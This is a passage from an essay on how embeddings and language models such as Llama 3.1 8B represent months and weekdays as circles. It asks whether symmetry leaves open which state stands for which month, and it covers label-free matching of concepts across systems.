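Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to a symmetry in the text itself. Their theory is about word embeddings, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. They took the 25,000 most common words in the English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. Let P(i, j) be the resulting frequency of the pair, and P(i) and P(j) the frequencies of the separate words. The theory uses the quantity

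M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

M is zero if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if more often. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as expected, M is about 0.67. Roughly speaking, the training algorithm gives each word a list of numbers such that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives M for that pair.

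Suppose that M for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. We number the months from January = 0 and put month i at an angle of 30i degrees. The cosine and sine of these angles make a list of two numbers for each month, and the product for two months is

cos(30i) cos(30j) + sin(30i) sin(30j) = cos(30(i − j)),

which depends only on the gap between them. One wave usually won't match the real values of M, but a sum of waves can match any values that depend only on the gap d:

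C(d) = c₀ + c₁ cos(30d) + c₂ cos(60d) + … + c₆ cos(180d).

A list with a cosine and a sine for each wave, scaled by the square root of that wave's coefficient c, therefore reproduces M exactly. This requires that no coefficient is negative, but Karkada and colleagues later relax this assumption. The waves are called Fourier modes. Months that are closer together occur together more often, and c₁ is the largest coefficient, so the embeddings form a simple circle in the plane where they vary most. The next wave goes round twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers have named after Pringles crisps.

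The embeddings that Karkada and colleagues made from Wikipedia have this shape, and so do the months in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The proof covers only the embeddings. The evidence for language models is that the predicted shapes match the measured ones.

### Forwards and backwards

These counts can't tell forwards from backwards. If "May" occurs five words after "April", then "April" occurs five words before "May", and the count includes both sides. So M(i, j) = M(j, i) for any two words. If M also depends only on how many months on j is from i, we can write it as C(j − i), and then

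C(j − i) = M(i, j) = M(j, i) = C(i − j).

Reversing the calendar sends each month i to −i (modulo 12). The reversed pair has the value M(−i, −j) = C(i − j). We have just shown that this equals C(j − i), the value for the original pair. So if every shift preserves the counts, every reflection does too, which gives 24 symmetries. There are no others if neighbouring months have the highest value of M, because any relabelling that preserves M must then keep neighbours together.

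Someone who had only these counts, without the months' names, could put the names back in 24 equally good ways. The counts therefore don't determine which month comes after which.

The text itself contains information about order that the counts leave out. People presumably write "from March to May" more often than "from May to March", and a language model reads words in order. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, which it could hardly have done without information about the direction of the calendar, since four months from January would be September if the year ran backwards. So the reflections are symmetries of the counts but not of the whole model's behavior.

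### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The months can form a circle even without data on how often they occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then made embeddings of 1,000 numbers per word, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products of the months' embeddings came close to the values of M that the researchers had removed.

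The embedding recovered the information from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" occur more often near "August". Many other words also vary with the time of year. When an embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are words in the vocabulary, it has to capture the patterns that many words share, so setting 144 of 625 million values to zero hardly affects it. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could have reproduced the zeros.

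Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore it, because people use them equally often all year. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words used.

"Ski" could serve as an anchor. If we know that it belongs to January, for example, only two of the 24 assignments remain. Knowing that "beach" belongs to July doesn't help us choose between them, because July is opposite January, but knowing that "hurricane" belongs to September does.

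But in these embeddings "ski" is just one more token, and nothing outside the text fixes what it stands for. Karkada and colleagues' own model of seasonal words makes the difficulty clear. Each word i has a time of year t_i at which people use it most, and the model implies that

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K depends only on the difference between the two times. If we add three months to every word's time of year, all the differences stay the same, and so do all the counts. "Ski" turns round the year together with "January", so it can't hold "January" in place.

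The model makes this exact by spreading its words evenly around the year. A real vocabulary is probably less even. To shift everything by three months, we would have to replace "ski" with a word related to April as "ski" is to January, and there may not be one. If there isn't, the shift no longer preserves the counts. The seasonal words then help to identify the months, but only by making the structure of the text less symmetric, which doesn't require any facts about skiing itself.

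The experiment doesn't show how far this goes in practice. Karkada and colleagues used the labelled months to work out which part of the year each seasonal word belongs to. They also measured the error after rotating the recovered circle to best fit the true one, so shifting every month one place around the circle would have given the same error.

Even someone who knows what skiing is would learn only the season from the word "ski", not the month. In Australian writing, "ski" presumably appears with "July".

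### How closely the months fit

Storan and colleagues measured how close the month counts are to symmetric, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced each value of M with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart. These averages account for 87% of the variation in the original values (R² = 0.87). Some of the other 13% is probably due to chance, because the corpus has only about 3,000 mentions of each month.

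With exact symmetry, neighbouring months would be 30 degrees apart on the main circle, and the median angle was 31 degrees. The cosine and sine of each wave should also have equal strength, but for the main circle the strengths were 2.17 and 1.59. Spread along each axis is proportional to the square root of the strength, so the circle is an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

The month of May causes a larger distortion. The corpus has 19,115 instances of "may", about six times as many as any other month, and most of them are the verb. Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 that stood next to a number or another month. This improved the fit of the predicted positions, raising the average similarity from 0.90 to 0.96 (where 1 is perfect). A language model can use context similarly. In Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues found that a bare "May" stays out of place in every layer, but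 the distortion fades if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

If May is displaced on the circle of months, no shift preserves the arrangement, and at most one reflection does, the one that keeps May and November in place. The displacement could help a codebreaker who knew English find May among twelve unlabelled points, but it reflects an accident of English spelling and corresponds to nothing in the calendar.

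Storan and colleagues compared their similarity of 0.96 with the average of 0.35 they got by shuffling the names of the months at random. There are 479,001,600 ways to arrange the names, and 24 of them, including the correct one, would score 0.96 because the experimenters rotate or flip each predicted circle to fit the data before comparing them.

### Choosing a base month

Their mathematics includes the same freedom, so they need a base month before they can match months with elements of a group. They treat the months as a torsor, which they describe as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". For any two months, exactly one shift takes the first to the second, but no month is itself the shift by zero. April corresponds to the shift by three if January is the base, and to the shift by one if March is.

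Storan and colleagues prove that the choice of base has no effect on the embeddings, because renaming the rows and columns of a table doesn't change any number in it. A researcher who writes "April is 3" is therefore adding a convention that isn't in the counts. April is three months from January whichever base is chosen.

### Chords and stars

The same theory applies to other symmetries. Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of the 24 major and minor chords occurred close together in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition moves every note of a chord by the same interval. Inversion turns the chord upside down, which exchanges major and minor. The transpositions and inversions together form a group of 24 operations.

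Assuming that all 24 operations (12 transpositions and 12 inversions) preserve the counts accounts for 82.2% of the variation, compared with 83.0% for the transpositions alone. As the theory predicts, the chords' embeddings form two interleaved circles in the order of the circle of fifths. If the counts have no further symmetries, anchoring one chord would fix all the others, because each operation takes C major to a different chord. With the months, anchoring January would still leave the others fixed only up to reflection.

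Storan and colleagues examined a continuous case by reanalysing activations that another team had recorded from Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. The activations lie roughly on a sphere, with weaker waves like those on the month circle. The angle between two objects in the sky accounts for 49% of the variation in how similar their activations are.

The example of the stars shows that the puzzle requires more than statistics that depend only on distance. Rotating the whole sky preserves every distance, but it is an automorphism of the stars only if each star lands where a star was. Because the stars are scattered irregularly, only the rotation that moves nothing does this. Accurate distances would therefore be enough to determine which pattern stands for which star. The months keep their symmetries because they are also evenly spaced.

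Years and places are also less symmetric than months. Karkada and colleagues found that the years from 1700 to 2020 form a curved line in the Wikipedia embeddings. A line with two ends can only be symmetric under reversal, and this curve lacks even that symmetry because the many articles about the world wars put kinks in it. They also studied the US states, which co-occur less often the farther apart they are on the map, but the states are laid out irregularly.

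### Seven states or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues saw signs that the weekday circle might be continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" gave a pattern slightly closer to Sunday's, and "very late on Monday" one slightly closer to Tuesday's. If the circle represents time continuously, the puzzle gets worse, because we could shift the week by any amount, even an hour or a minute, giving infinitely many assignments.

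Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activation patterns for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the pattern along the curve in equal steps at the second layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. A small movement along the curve affected a late layer 3.7 times as much between days as it did at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. An earlier team had reported a smooth response, but they intervened close to the output, where fewer layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

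Gupta and colleagues next used sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", with various times and days. The time shifted the pattern towards a neighbouring day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. They then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". When they moved the day's pattern halfway to the next day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the pattern equally far in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by more than an hour. So the model does represent the time of day, but outside the ring.

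They also looked for uncertainty between two days, using sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". Most of the patterns stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were further apart, hardly any patterns lay in the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a discrete state, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. But the three experiments support each other and seem convincing for the weekdays. That brings the puzzle back to its original form, with seven states and at most 14 symmetries.

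They also took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that name with each of the other six. The patterns for any one day varied widely between excerpts, but most of this variation disappeared when they subtracted the average of the seven patterns for each excerpt. The preceding text therefore moves all seven days together and hardly turns the circle, so each day's token keeps its own direction from one text to another. If the text did turn the circle, the direction that goes with "Monday" in one excerpt might go with "Tuesday" in another.

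The seven weekday states are unevenly spaced, with neighbouring days between 44.3 and 59.8 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 in a regular heptagon. If the exact angles are part of the structure, almost certainly only the identity relabelling preserves it. If only the order counts, every cyclic shift of the days preserves it.

### Which irregularities matter

The models' mistakes also depend on the starting day. Engels and colleagues list every weekday question that Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B got wrong, and we can sort the list by starting day.

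| Starting day | Llama 3 8B, wrong of 7 | Mistral 7B, wrong of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 4 |
| Thursday | 5 | 2 |
| Friday | 6 | 2 |
| Saturday | 2 | 1 |
| Sunday | 3 | 3 |

If a model's processing were symmetric under shifts, every entry in its column would be the same. The model could still make mistakes, but they would be the same from every starting day, as when the scheduling network C gives every answer a day early. All 20 of Llama's wrong answers are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, so it seems biased towards those words.

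Exact symmetry is therefore rare. The counts don't depend on direction at all, because Karkada and colleagues counted words on both sides. Shift symmetry is exact in their theoretical model because they assumed it. In real text, it is a good approximation for the months. For the weekdays, the order round the circle is clear, but the spacing is uneven and the models' behaviour isn't symmetric at all.

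The puzzle can still arise for real language models, even though the slightest irregularity is enough to rule out a shift. An irregularity among the states helps to settle what they stand for only if it corresponds to something about the days and later processing responds to it. The uneven angles don't correspond to anything in the calendar, where every day is 24 hours long. They might correspond to how often people mention two days together, but that is a fact about writing rather than about the days. Llama's bias toward midweek answers clearly affects its output, but it doesn't correspond to any fact about the week that would help with the sum.

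Mistral's point for "weekend" is more promising. Its two neighbours among the seven days are the states for Saturday and Sunday. If we include "weekend" in the domain and add the relation "the day after", only one assignment fits, even if we don't know in advance what any of the tokens means. But it isn't clear whether Mistral's later layers use that point. Engels and colleagues inserted points all round the circle, including some between the days, but they recorded only which day the model then gave as the answer to a sum, so we can't tell from their results whether it treats Saturday and Sunday as the weekend.

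## How Llama computes with months and weekdays

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model that Meta released in 2024, arranges the months in a circle when it reads a word such as "August". Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as the number 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. If it turned halfway round the circle instead, it would also reach February, but the computation would then have the symmetry of the circle, because a half turn is the same operation wherever it starts.

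### Mistakes at the end of the year

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", and similar questions about weekdays and the 24 hours of the day. When the interval was no longer than one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December.

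If Llama added months by rotating around a circle, four months after November should be no harder to compute than four months after January. Of the 144 month questions with intervals of up to a year, 66 have answers in the same calendar year, and Llama got all of these right. Its overall score was 82%, so it correctly answered only about two-thirds of the 78 questions whose answers fall in the next year.

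This is only a weak hint that the year has a beginning and an end for Llama, because the scores depend heavily on wording. The slightly older Llama 3 8B got almost every month question right when Engels and colleagues introduced them as "calendar math", but Llama 3.1 8B got only 19% right when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

### Swapping parts of two questions

Better evidence comes from interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the model on one question, saves part of an activation pattern, and inserts it at the same place while the model answers another question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this as setting a variable to the value it would have had for a different input.

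The variable is hard to find because, by the middle layers, the 4,096 numbers at the last token of the question encode the month and the interval mixed together. Feucht and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained a search procedure to find a few directions in this 4,096-dimensional space (eight for the months) along which swapping values between two questions changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. They trained the procedure on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested it on another 512.

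Suppose the saved pattern comes from "three months after January" and the model is now answering "one month after July". The correct answers are April and August.

| Part swapped in | Predicted answer | Success, months | Success, weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting month or day | February (one month after January) | 93.4% | 98.7% |
| Interval | October (three months after July) | 97.5% | 98.5% |
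| Answer | April | 85.2% | 98.3% |

The first two swaps work just before the neurons of layer 18 act (the model has 32 layers). Just after they act, swapping the starting month succeeds about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer begins to work. The neurons of layer 18 therefore seem to combine the month with the interval.

But these swaps don't show how the neurons combine them. A model that rotated around a circle of months would give the same three answers. So would one that counted January as 2 and subtracted the extra 1 at the end, much as scheduling network B shifts every day at the input and shifts it back at the output.

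### Moving a sum from one task to another

To see which numbers Llama uses, if any, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between month questions and plain sums. They took the answer part from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition prompt. If Llama had computed 8 + 6, it should now print 14. Across the month questions, it printed the expected sum, or the expected sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never printed a month. (The extra 100 may appear because sums of months are too small to need a hundreds digit.)

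The answer to a question can be March because the sum is 3 or because it is 15. On a circle of months, both sums would lead to the same point. In the addition prompts they led to different numbers, so at this stage Llama hasn't yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

The reverse experiment also worked. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the answer part from "6+8=" into a month question, Llama tended to answer "February". These swaps succeeded about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without intervention.

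The experiment also helps show which step causes Llama's mistakes. Llama gives the wrong month for twenty months after October, but moving its activations into an addition prompt can still produce the correct sum, 30. For questions Llama had answered wrongly, 63% of interventions produced the correct sum, so the addition had often succeeded and the conversion back to a month had failed. Printing the sum gives Llama's states a second use, which network C's states also needed before we could tell which part was at fault.

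### Circles of numbers

The circles Llama uses for addition are circles of numbers, not of months or weekdays. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a plain-language account of the same research by Goodfire, the company where much of it was done. It explains that each number has a position on several circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. These periods suit decimal numbers, but they don't include 7 for weekdays or 12 for months.

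To add 6 and 8, Llama adds their positions on each circle separately. The result is 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5 and 4 on the circle of 10. Both 4 and 14 have these three positions, but 4 should become April and 14 February. The circle of 20 can distinguish them because it puts them on opposite sides.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Plain sums use all 28, while the month questions rely mainly on 16 of them and the weekday questions on 15. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, on months from 81% to 37%, and on weekdays from 92% to 41%. When they instead switched off all the neurons in the layer except these 28, Llama still answered 78% of the month questions and 90% of the weekday questions correctly.

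The evidence from steering is weaker. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums alone to find the number circles, then used those probes to change the sum inside a month question. On average, the answer moved to the intended month. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the method largely failed on some questions, such as three months after January. The features they found may therefore be only part of what later layers use. They also didn't work out how Llama converts 14 into February, and they didn't test subtraction or any other model.

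A 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, raises a more general worry about this kind of evidence. It implies that, under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, if we allow arbitrarily complicated mappings between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. A successful interchange intervention would then mean little. Geiger and colleagues accept such mappings as implementations, but think a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases.

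The addition account does well by that standard. Its mappings are simple, using at most 16 directions, and what the experimenters learned from plain sums carried over to months. I find this transfer the most convincing part of the work, because training the search procedure for months did not require its states to produce the right numbers in a sum.

### Why August is not interchangeable with September

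Shifting every month forward by one would preserve the whole computation if Llama only rotated around a circle of months, but it doesn't preserve addition. December plus 1 and November plus 2 both give 13. After the shift, they become January plus 1, which is 2, and December plus 2, which is 14. The single state for 13 would then have to correspond to both 2 and 14.

No other relabelling works either. With intervals of up to two years, the numbers run from 1 to 36, and a relabelling must preserve the relation a + b = c. Only 1 is not the sum of two numbers in this range, so it must stay in place. Then 2 must stay because 2 = 1 + 1, 3 because 3 = 2 + 1, and so on. The months, numbered 1 to 12, therefore keep their numbers.

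Addition modulo 12 has four automorphisms because its sums wrap around. Llama adds first and only then wraps the result around to the start of the year, so its addition step lacks even those four symmetries.

Some symmetry returns if we consider one of the number circles alone. On the circle of 10, multiplying every position by 3 preserves addition. For example, 8 + 6 = 4 becomes 4 + 8 = 2. But the mechanism as a whole doesn't have this symmetry, because the multiplication would take the months' positions out of the order Llama uses, and the conversion from sums to months would no longer work.

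The state for August contributes 8 to the sum, which no other month's state does. It does this without Llama needing a camera, calendar or clock. If the target domain is the list of months from January to December, only one assignment of months to states preserves the relations that Llama uses, so symmetry doesn't leave open which month each state represents.

### Is January first only in words?

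Someone might reply that this conclusion depends on which month is counted first. The early Roman year began in March, so August, then called Sextilis, was the sixth month. A model trained on Roman texts might compute 6 + 6 = 12 and convert 12 into February, then the last month, reaching the same answer as Llama through a different number. Llama presumably learned its numbering from text, where "August" and "8" both appear in dates, so perhaps January's position as the first month is just another fact about words.

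The reply is right about where Llama got the numbering, but the numbering still limits how we can relabel the words. In the relabelling argument, we could shift every word and state together because only the order of the days mattered. Once number words are included, we can't shift the months and leave the numbers alone, since "August" would then go with 9. We can't shift the numbers too, because addition isn't symmetric under shifts. The text is therefore less symmetric than the circle of months, and Llama uses this asymmetry.

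January's place is also more than a fact about words, since the number of the year changes when January begins, and people arrange accounts, contracts and holidays accordingly. This is a convention, but a network can represent conventional facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The numbering doesn't by itself connect the word "January" to the months that people call by that name. Whether tokens already have a meaning from their use is a separate question. The numbering also doesn't indicate what month it is now.

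The reply is stronger for weekdays. Some calendars start the week on Monday and others on Sunday, and Llama's numbering matches neither. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday answers into addition prompts, the sums came out four higher than they would if Monday were 1, so Monday seems to count as 5. But when they used the number circles to steer Llama on weekday questions, treating Saturday as 0 worked best, which makes Monday 2.

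These two numberings may be compatible. For weekdays, the experimenters steered only the circles of 2, 5 and 10, which together fix just the last digit of a sum. If Llama treats a last digit of 2 as 12, it will get Monday, because 12 is one week more than 5. The same calculation works for the other six days. But Feucht and colleagues call the matter messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

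Llama counts Monday as 5, which would match its place in the week only if the week began on Thursday. As far as I know, no calendar does that. Llama could have counted Monday as 1 or 6 and given the same answers, as long as it converted the sums back to match. Its numbering of the months matches the calendar, but its numbering of the days, like the uneven angles between them, corresponds to nothing in the week. So although each day's state has its own role in the addition, that role doesn't make it the state for Monday rather than Tuesday. If the week has no first day, all seven assignments that preserve the order of the days remain possible, unless the words determine which is right.

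### When a circle is there but the computation doesn't turn it

Llama still uses the circle of months. Engels and colleagues' edits to it change the answer until about layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the information from the day's or month's token to the last token. This fits the addition account, because Llama can use a position on the circle to look up a number, just as we can read "8" beside August on a circular calendar without turning it. Changing the position changes the number and therefore the answer. An intervention that moves the position from August to September therefore shows that position matters, but not that the model rotates anything.

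At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer begins to emerge at layer 18. The model seems to convert a circle of months into numbers and then convert back to a circle.

That second circle matters close to the output. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the patterns for each answer in layer 28 of the same model and moved the activations along it. The model's preferred answer passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the activations in a straight line across the circle, the preferred answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Gupta and colleagues contrasted this smooth late-layer response with the steps in their own results. It doesn't contradict Feucht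 and colleagues, because the model has finished the addition by layer 28.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some geometry in the same model has hardly any effect on its answers. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B and six other models sentences about a conference scheduled between two dates, such as 13 January and 13 March. In each sentence, this period was the same length as the one between 13 May and a date the model had to supply. To answer "July", the model has to work out the gap between the first two months and apply it to the third.

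Arora and colleagues varied all three months and used averages to isolate, for each pair of months, the part of the last token's activation that depends jointly on that pair. All three parts were neatly arranged by the gap between the two months, so a probe would have found all of them. But in Llama, deleting the part for the first two months around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, while deleting either of the others made little difference. Control experiments suggested that such arrangements can arise simply because the month words occur together.

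Finding a circle doesn't show that content is fixed only up to rotation, because the later processing would also have to treat every position alike. If F(m, k) is the state the model computes from month m and interval k, moving m forward one place would have to move F(m, k) forward one place, for every m and k. Llama's correct answers have this property, as any correct answers must, but its sums don't. Moving from November to December raises the sum by 1, while moving from December to January lowers it by 11.

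### What the numbering does to the four views

Those who think invariants are enough still have to specify which month is which here. To explain why Llama does worse on four months after November than on four months after January, they have to mention that November is number 11. This is consistent with their view, because the only automorphism of the numbered list is the identity, so "is number 11" is also an invariant. Their view works better for the task that Arora and colleagues studied. The gap from January to March is the same as the gap from May to July, and the model relies on a state arranged by that gap. The model still performed well when the researchers replaced this state with the corresponding one from a question about clock hours.

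The months don't support the objection that a structural theory leaves out content, if the theory includes the relations the mechanism uses as well as the shape of the activations. The weekdays still support it, because Llama's numbers for them don't correspond to anything in the week.

Anyone who relies on inputs and outputs to fix content must accept that an internal role can separate the months without a sensor. But the experimenters found that role by making the model print numbers, and they could read "14" only because they already knew what number words meant. With the month questions alone, every swap would have given the same result if January had corresponded to 2.

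The model's internals turned out to settle which of the 12 shifts of the months is correct, though the choice had looked arbitrary. This is awkward for those who think the content was never determinate. Quine's argument from proxy functions still applies, as it does to any domain, but the symmetry of the year no longer strengthens it.

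## Matching concepts across systems without labels

Once we add number words to the months, August goes with 8 and can't change places with September. A whole vocabulary contains far more relations, so perhaps none of its items could change places. A structure is rigid if its only automorphism is the one that changes nothing. In a rigid domain, only one assignment of states to items preserves all the relations.

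In 1991 the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed that we could rename every entry in CYC, an enormous database of general knowledge, as G001, G002 and so on, and then work out what each original name must have been (as reported in Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002, *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*). Researchers can test similar claims by removing the labels from two systems that represent the same things, pairing the items by their relations alone, and then checking the pairs against the labels.

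### Pairing concepts by their similarities

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program called ABSURDIST to answer a philosophical objection from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. Fodor and Lepore argued that if concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, then two people with different beliefs may have no concepts in common. For example, Joan might believe that mushrooms grow from spores while John believes they grow from seeds. Goldstone and Rogosky reply that Joan's and John's concepts can correspond without being identical, as long as they play equivalent roles.

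The program starts with two tables, which give the distance D between every two concepts in system A and between every two in system B. For each concept q in A and x in B, it keeps a number C(q, x) between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it pairs them. All these numbers start near 0.5, with a little random variation. At each step the program computes

N(q, x) = αE(q, x) + βR(q, x) − χI(q, x)

and adds N × (1 − C) to C if N is positive, or N × C if N is negative.

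E is any outside evidence that q and x belong together, and in the main simulations it has no weight. I is the average strength of the rival pairs, which give q or x a different partner. R is the support from other concepts:

R(q, x) = Σ S(D(q, r), D(x, y)) × C(r, y) / (n − 1)

The sum covers every other concept r in A and y in B, and n is the number of concepts in the smaller system. S is e to the power of minus the difference between the two distances, so it is 1 when they are equal. Pairing q with x therefore gains support when q is as far from r as x is from y, but only to the extent that the program already pairs r with y.

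For example, let A and B be identical triangles with sides of 3, 4 and 5, and let every C start at 0.5. For the corner of A where the sides of 3 and 5 meet, R is 0.57 with its true counterpart in B and 0.47 with each of B's other two corners. I is the same for every pair, so C becomes higher for the true pair than for the other two, and this difference then strengthens the other true pairs.

Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a square and made a copy in which they moved each point slightly. With noise of 0.3%, their program recovered every pair in fewer than half of the trials with three points, but in 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Each extra point adds distances that help to identify the others, even though the chance of guessing every pair correctly falls from one in 6 with three points to one in 1.3 trillion with fifteen. The program usually found either all the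 pairs or none.

Setting one correct pair to full strength at the start greatly improved the program's matching, because that pair helped it find others. With fifteen points and twice as much noise, the program found 31% of the pairs on average without this help. Simply adding one correct pair to its results would have raised the average to 35.6%, and the actual improvement was far greater. The benefit generally grew with the size of the system.

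Among random points, the structure already determines the answer, and an anchor helps the program find it despite the noise. The anchor in the weekday puzzle instead supplies information missing from the structure of the ring.

### Matches that are wrong but fit

If we gave ABSURDIST two copies of the weekday ring with only the distances between days, it would have no basis for choosing among the 14 symmetric matches. Every day has two others one step away, two at two steps and two at three, so if every C started at exactly 0.5, every pair would always receive the same support. Random variation in the starting values could tip the program towards a complete match, but it would favour each of the 14 equally, so the right one would come up at most once in 14 trials on average.

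Two items can have the same set of distances to the other items without being interchangeable. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, two of the five points both lie 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the others. The program still distinguishes them every time, because the points at those distances have different relations to one another. On the ring, the neighbours are alike too, so comparing the neighbours, or their neighbours, doesn't help.

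Noise can also make the wrong match fit best when the domain is only nearly symmetric. Suppose three towns lie along a road. Joan thinks the first gap is 10 miles and the second 11, while John thinks the first is 11 and the second 10. Pairing each town with itself leaves two of the three distances off by a mile, but reversing the order makes all three agree. A program that matches towns by distance alone will therefore pair Joan's first town with John's last.

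Adding a fourth town, 39 miles beyond the third, prevents this mistake. The squared differences between the distances sum to 3 for the correct match and 883 for a match that reverses the first three towns. So a larger system helps when the new items relate differently to items that were nearly interchangeable.

### Translating between embedding models

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that much larger systems than these can be matched without labels, using embeddings of whole passages. Two embedding models usually turn the same passage into lists of numbers that look unrelated. For each pair of models, they embedded a million passages with one and a million different passages with the other, so no passage was embedded by both. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate either model's lists into a shared space and from there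 into the other model's lists.

The network learns to translate without examples of correct translations. Training rewards it for producing lists that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, for recovering the original list after translating it there and back, and for preserving the similarities between passages. When the experimenters left out either of the last two rewards, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

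To test the translations, they used new passages in batches of 8,192 and checked whether each translated list was closer to the second model's list for the same passage than to any other. For models built on different underlying networks, this was true between 82% and 100% of the time. (Models with the same underlying network are a poor test, since comparing their lists without any translation works about as well.)

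The method, trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia, did less well on unfamiliar material. With medical records, its accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%. Even in the worst case, the right record ranked about 1,400th of 8,192 on average, compared with around 4,096th by chance. This suggests that the translations were often in the right region but not precise enough to separate similar records. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as captions, ranged from zero to 72%.

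Training was also unreliable. In a test with two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several times and kept the best run. Low accuracy could mean that a run settled on a wrong match that fits nearly as well as the right one, or that it found no good fit at all.

### Matching pictures with words

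Two text models learn from similar text, so it's less surprising that their structures agree. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match pictures with words. They averaged a vision model's embeddings over the pictures in each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, and a language model's embeddings over several descriptions of it. They then looked for the pairing π that minimises

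Σ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))²,

where X(i, j) is the distance between two categories in the vision model and Y gives distances in the language model. This total is a form of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. If the categories had an exact symmetry, several pairings would tie for the lowest total, and Schnaus and colleagues mention symmetry as one reason why a match may be ambiguous.

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to find the best one for certain. Most of the vision models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The highest accuracy came from DINOv2, which reached 80% on one collection of pictures and 100% on another with the same ten categories. DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions, so its success is better evidence of shared structure than CLIP's. (When a single pairing gets eight categories right out of ten, it must have swapped the other two.)

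The experimenters also accurately matched some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairing to choose categories whose distances agreed well. Such sets exist, but someone without labels couldn't have found them this way. Accuracy fell as the sets grew, and some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no visual counterpart to match.

Wrong pairings can also fit quite well. In one comparison with ten categories, the total was 1.81 for random pairings and 0.32 for the best pairing, which was entirely correct. A standard search method reduced the total to 0.55 but paired only 38% of the categories correctly. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* found a related limit in people, whose visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials matched by category but not item by item.

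### The symmetry of colour space

Colour is a harder test because it looks nearly symmetric. John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person the experience that a marigold produces in another. Both people would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so neither would notice the difference. This case, which philosophers call an inverted spectrum, concerns what colours are like to see rather than what internal states stand for, but it raises the same question about which relabellings preserve the relations.

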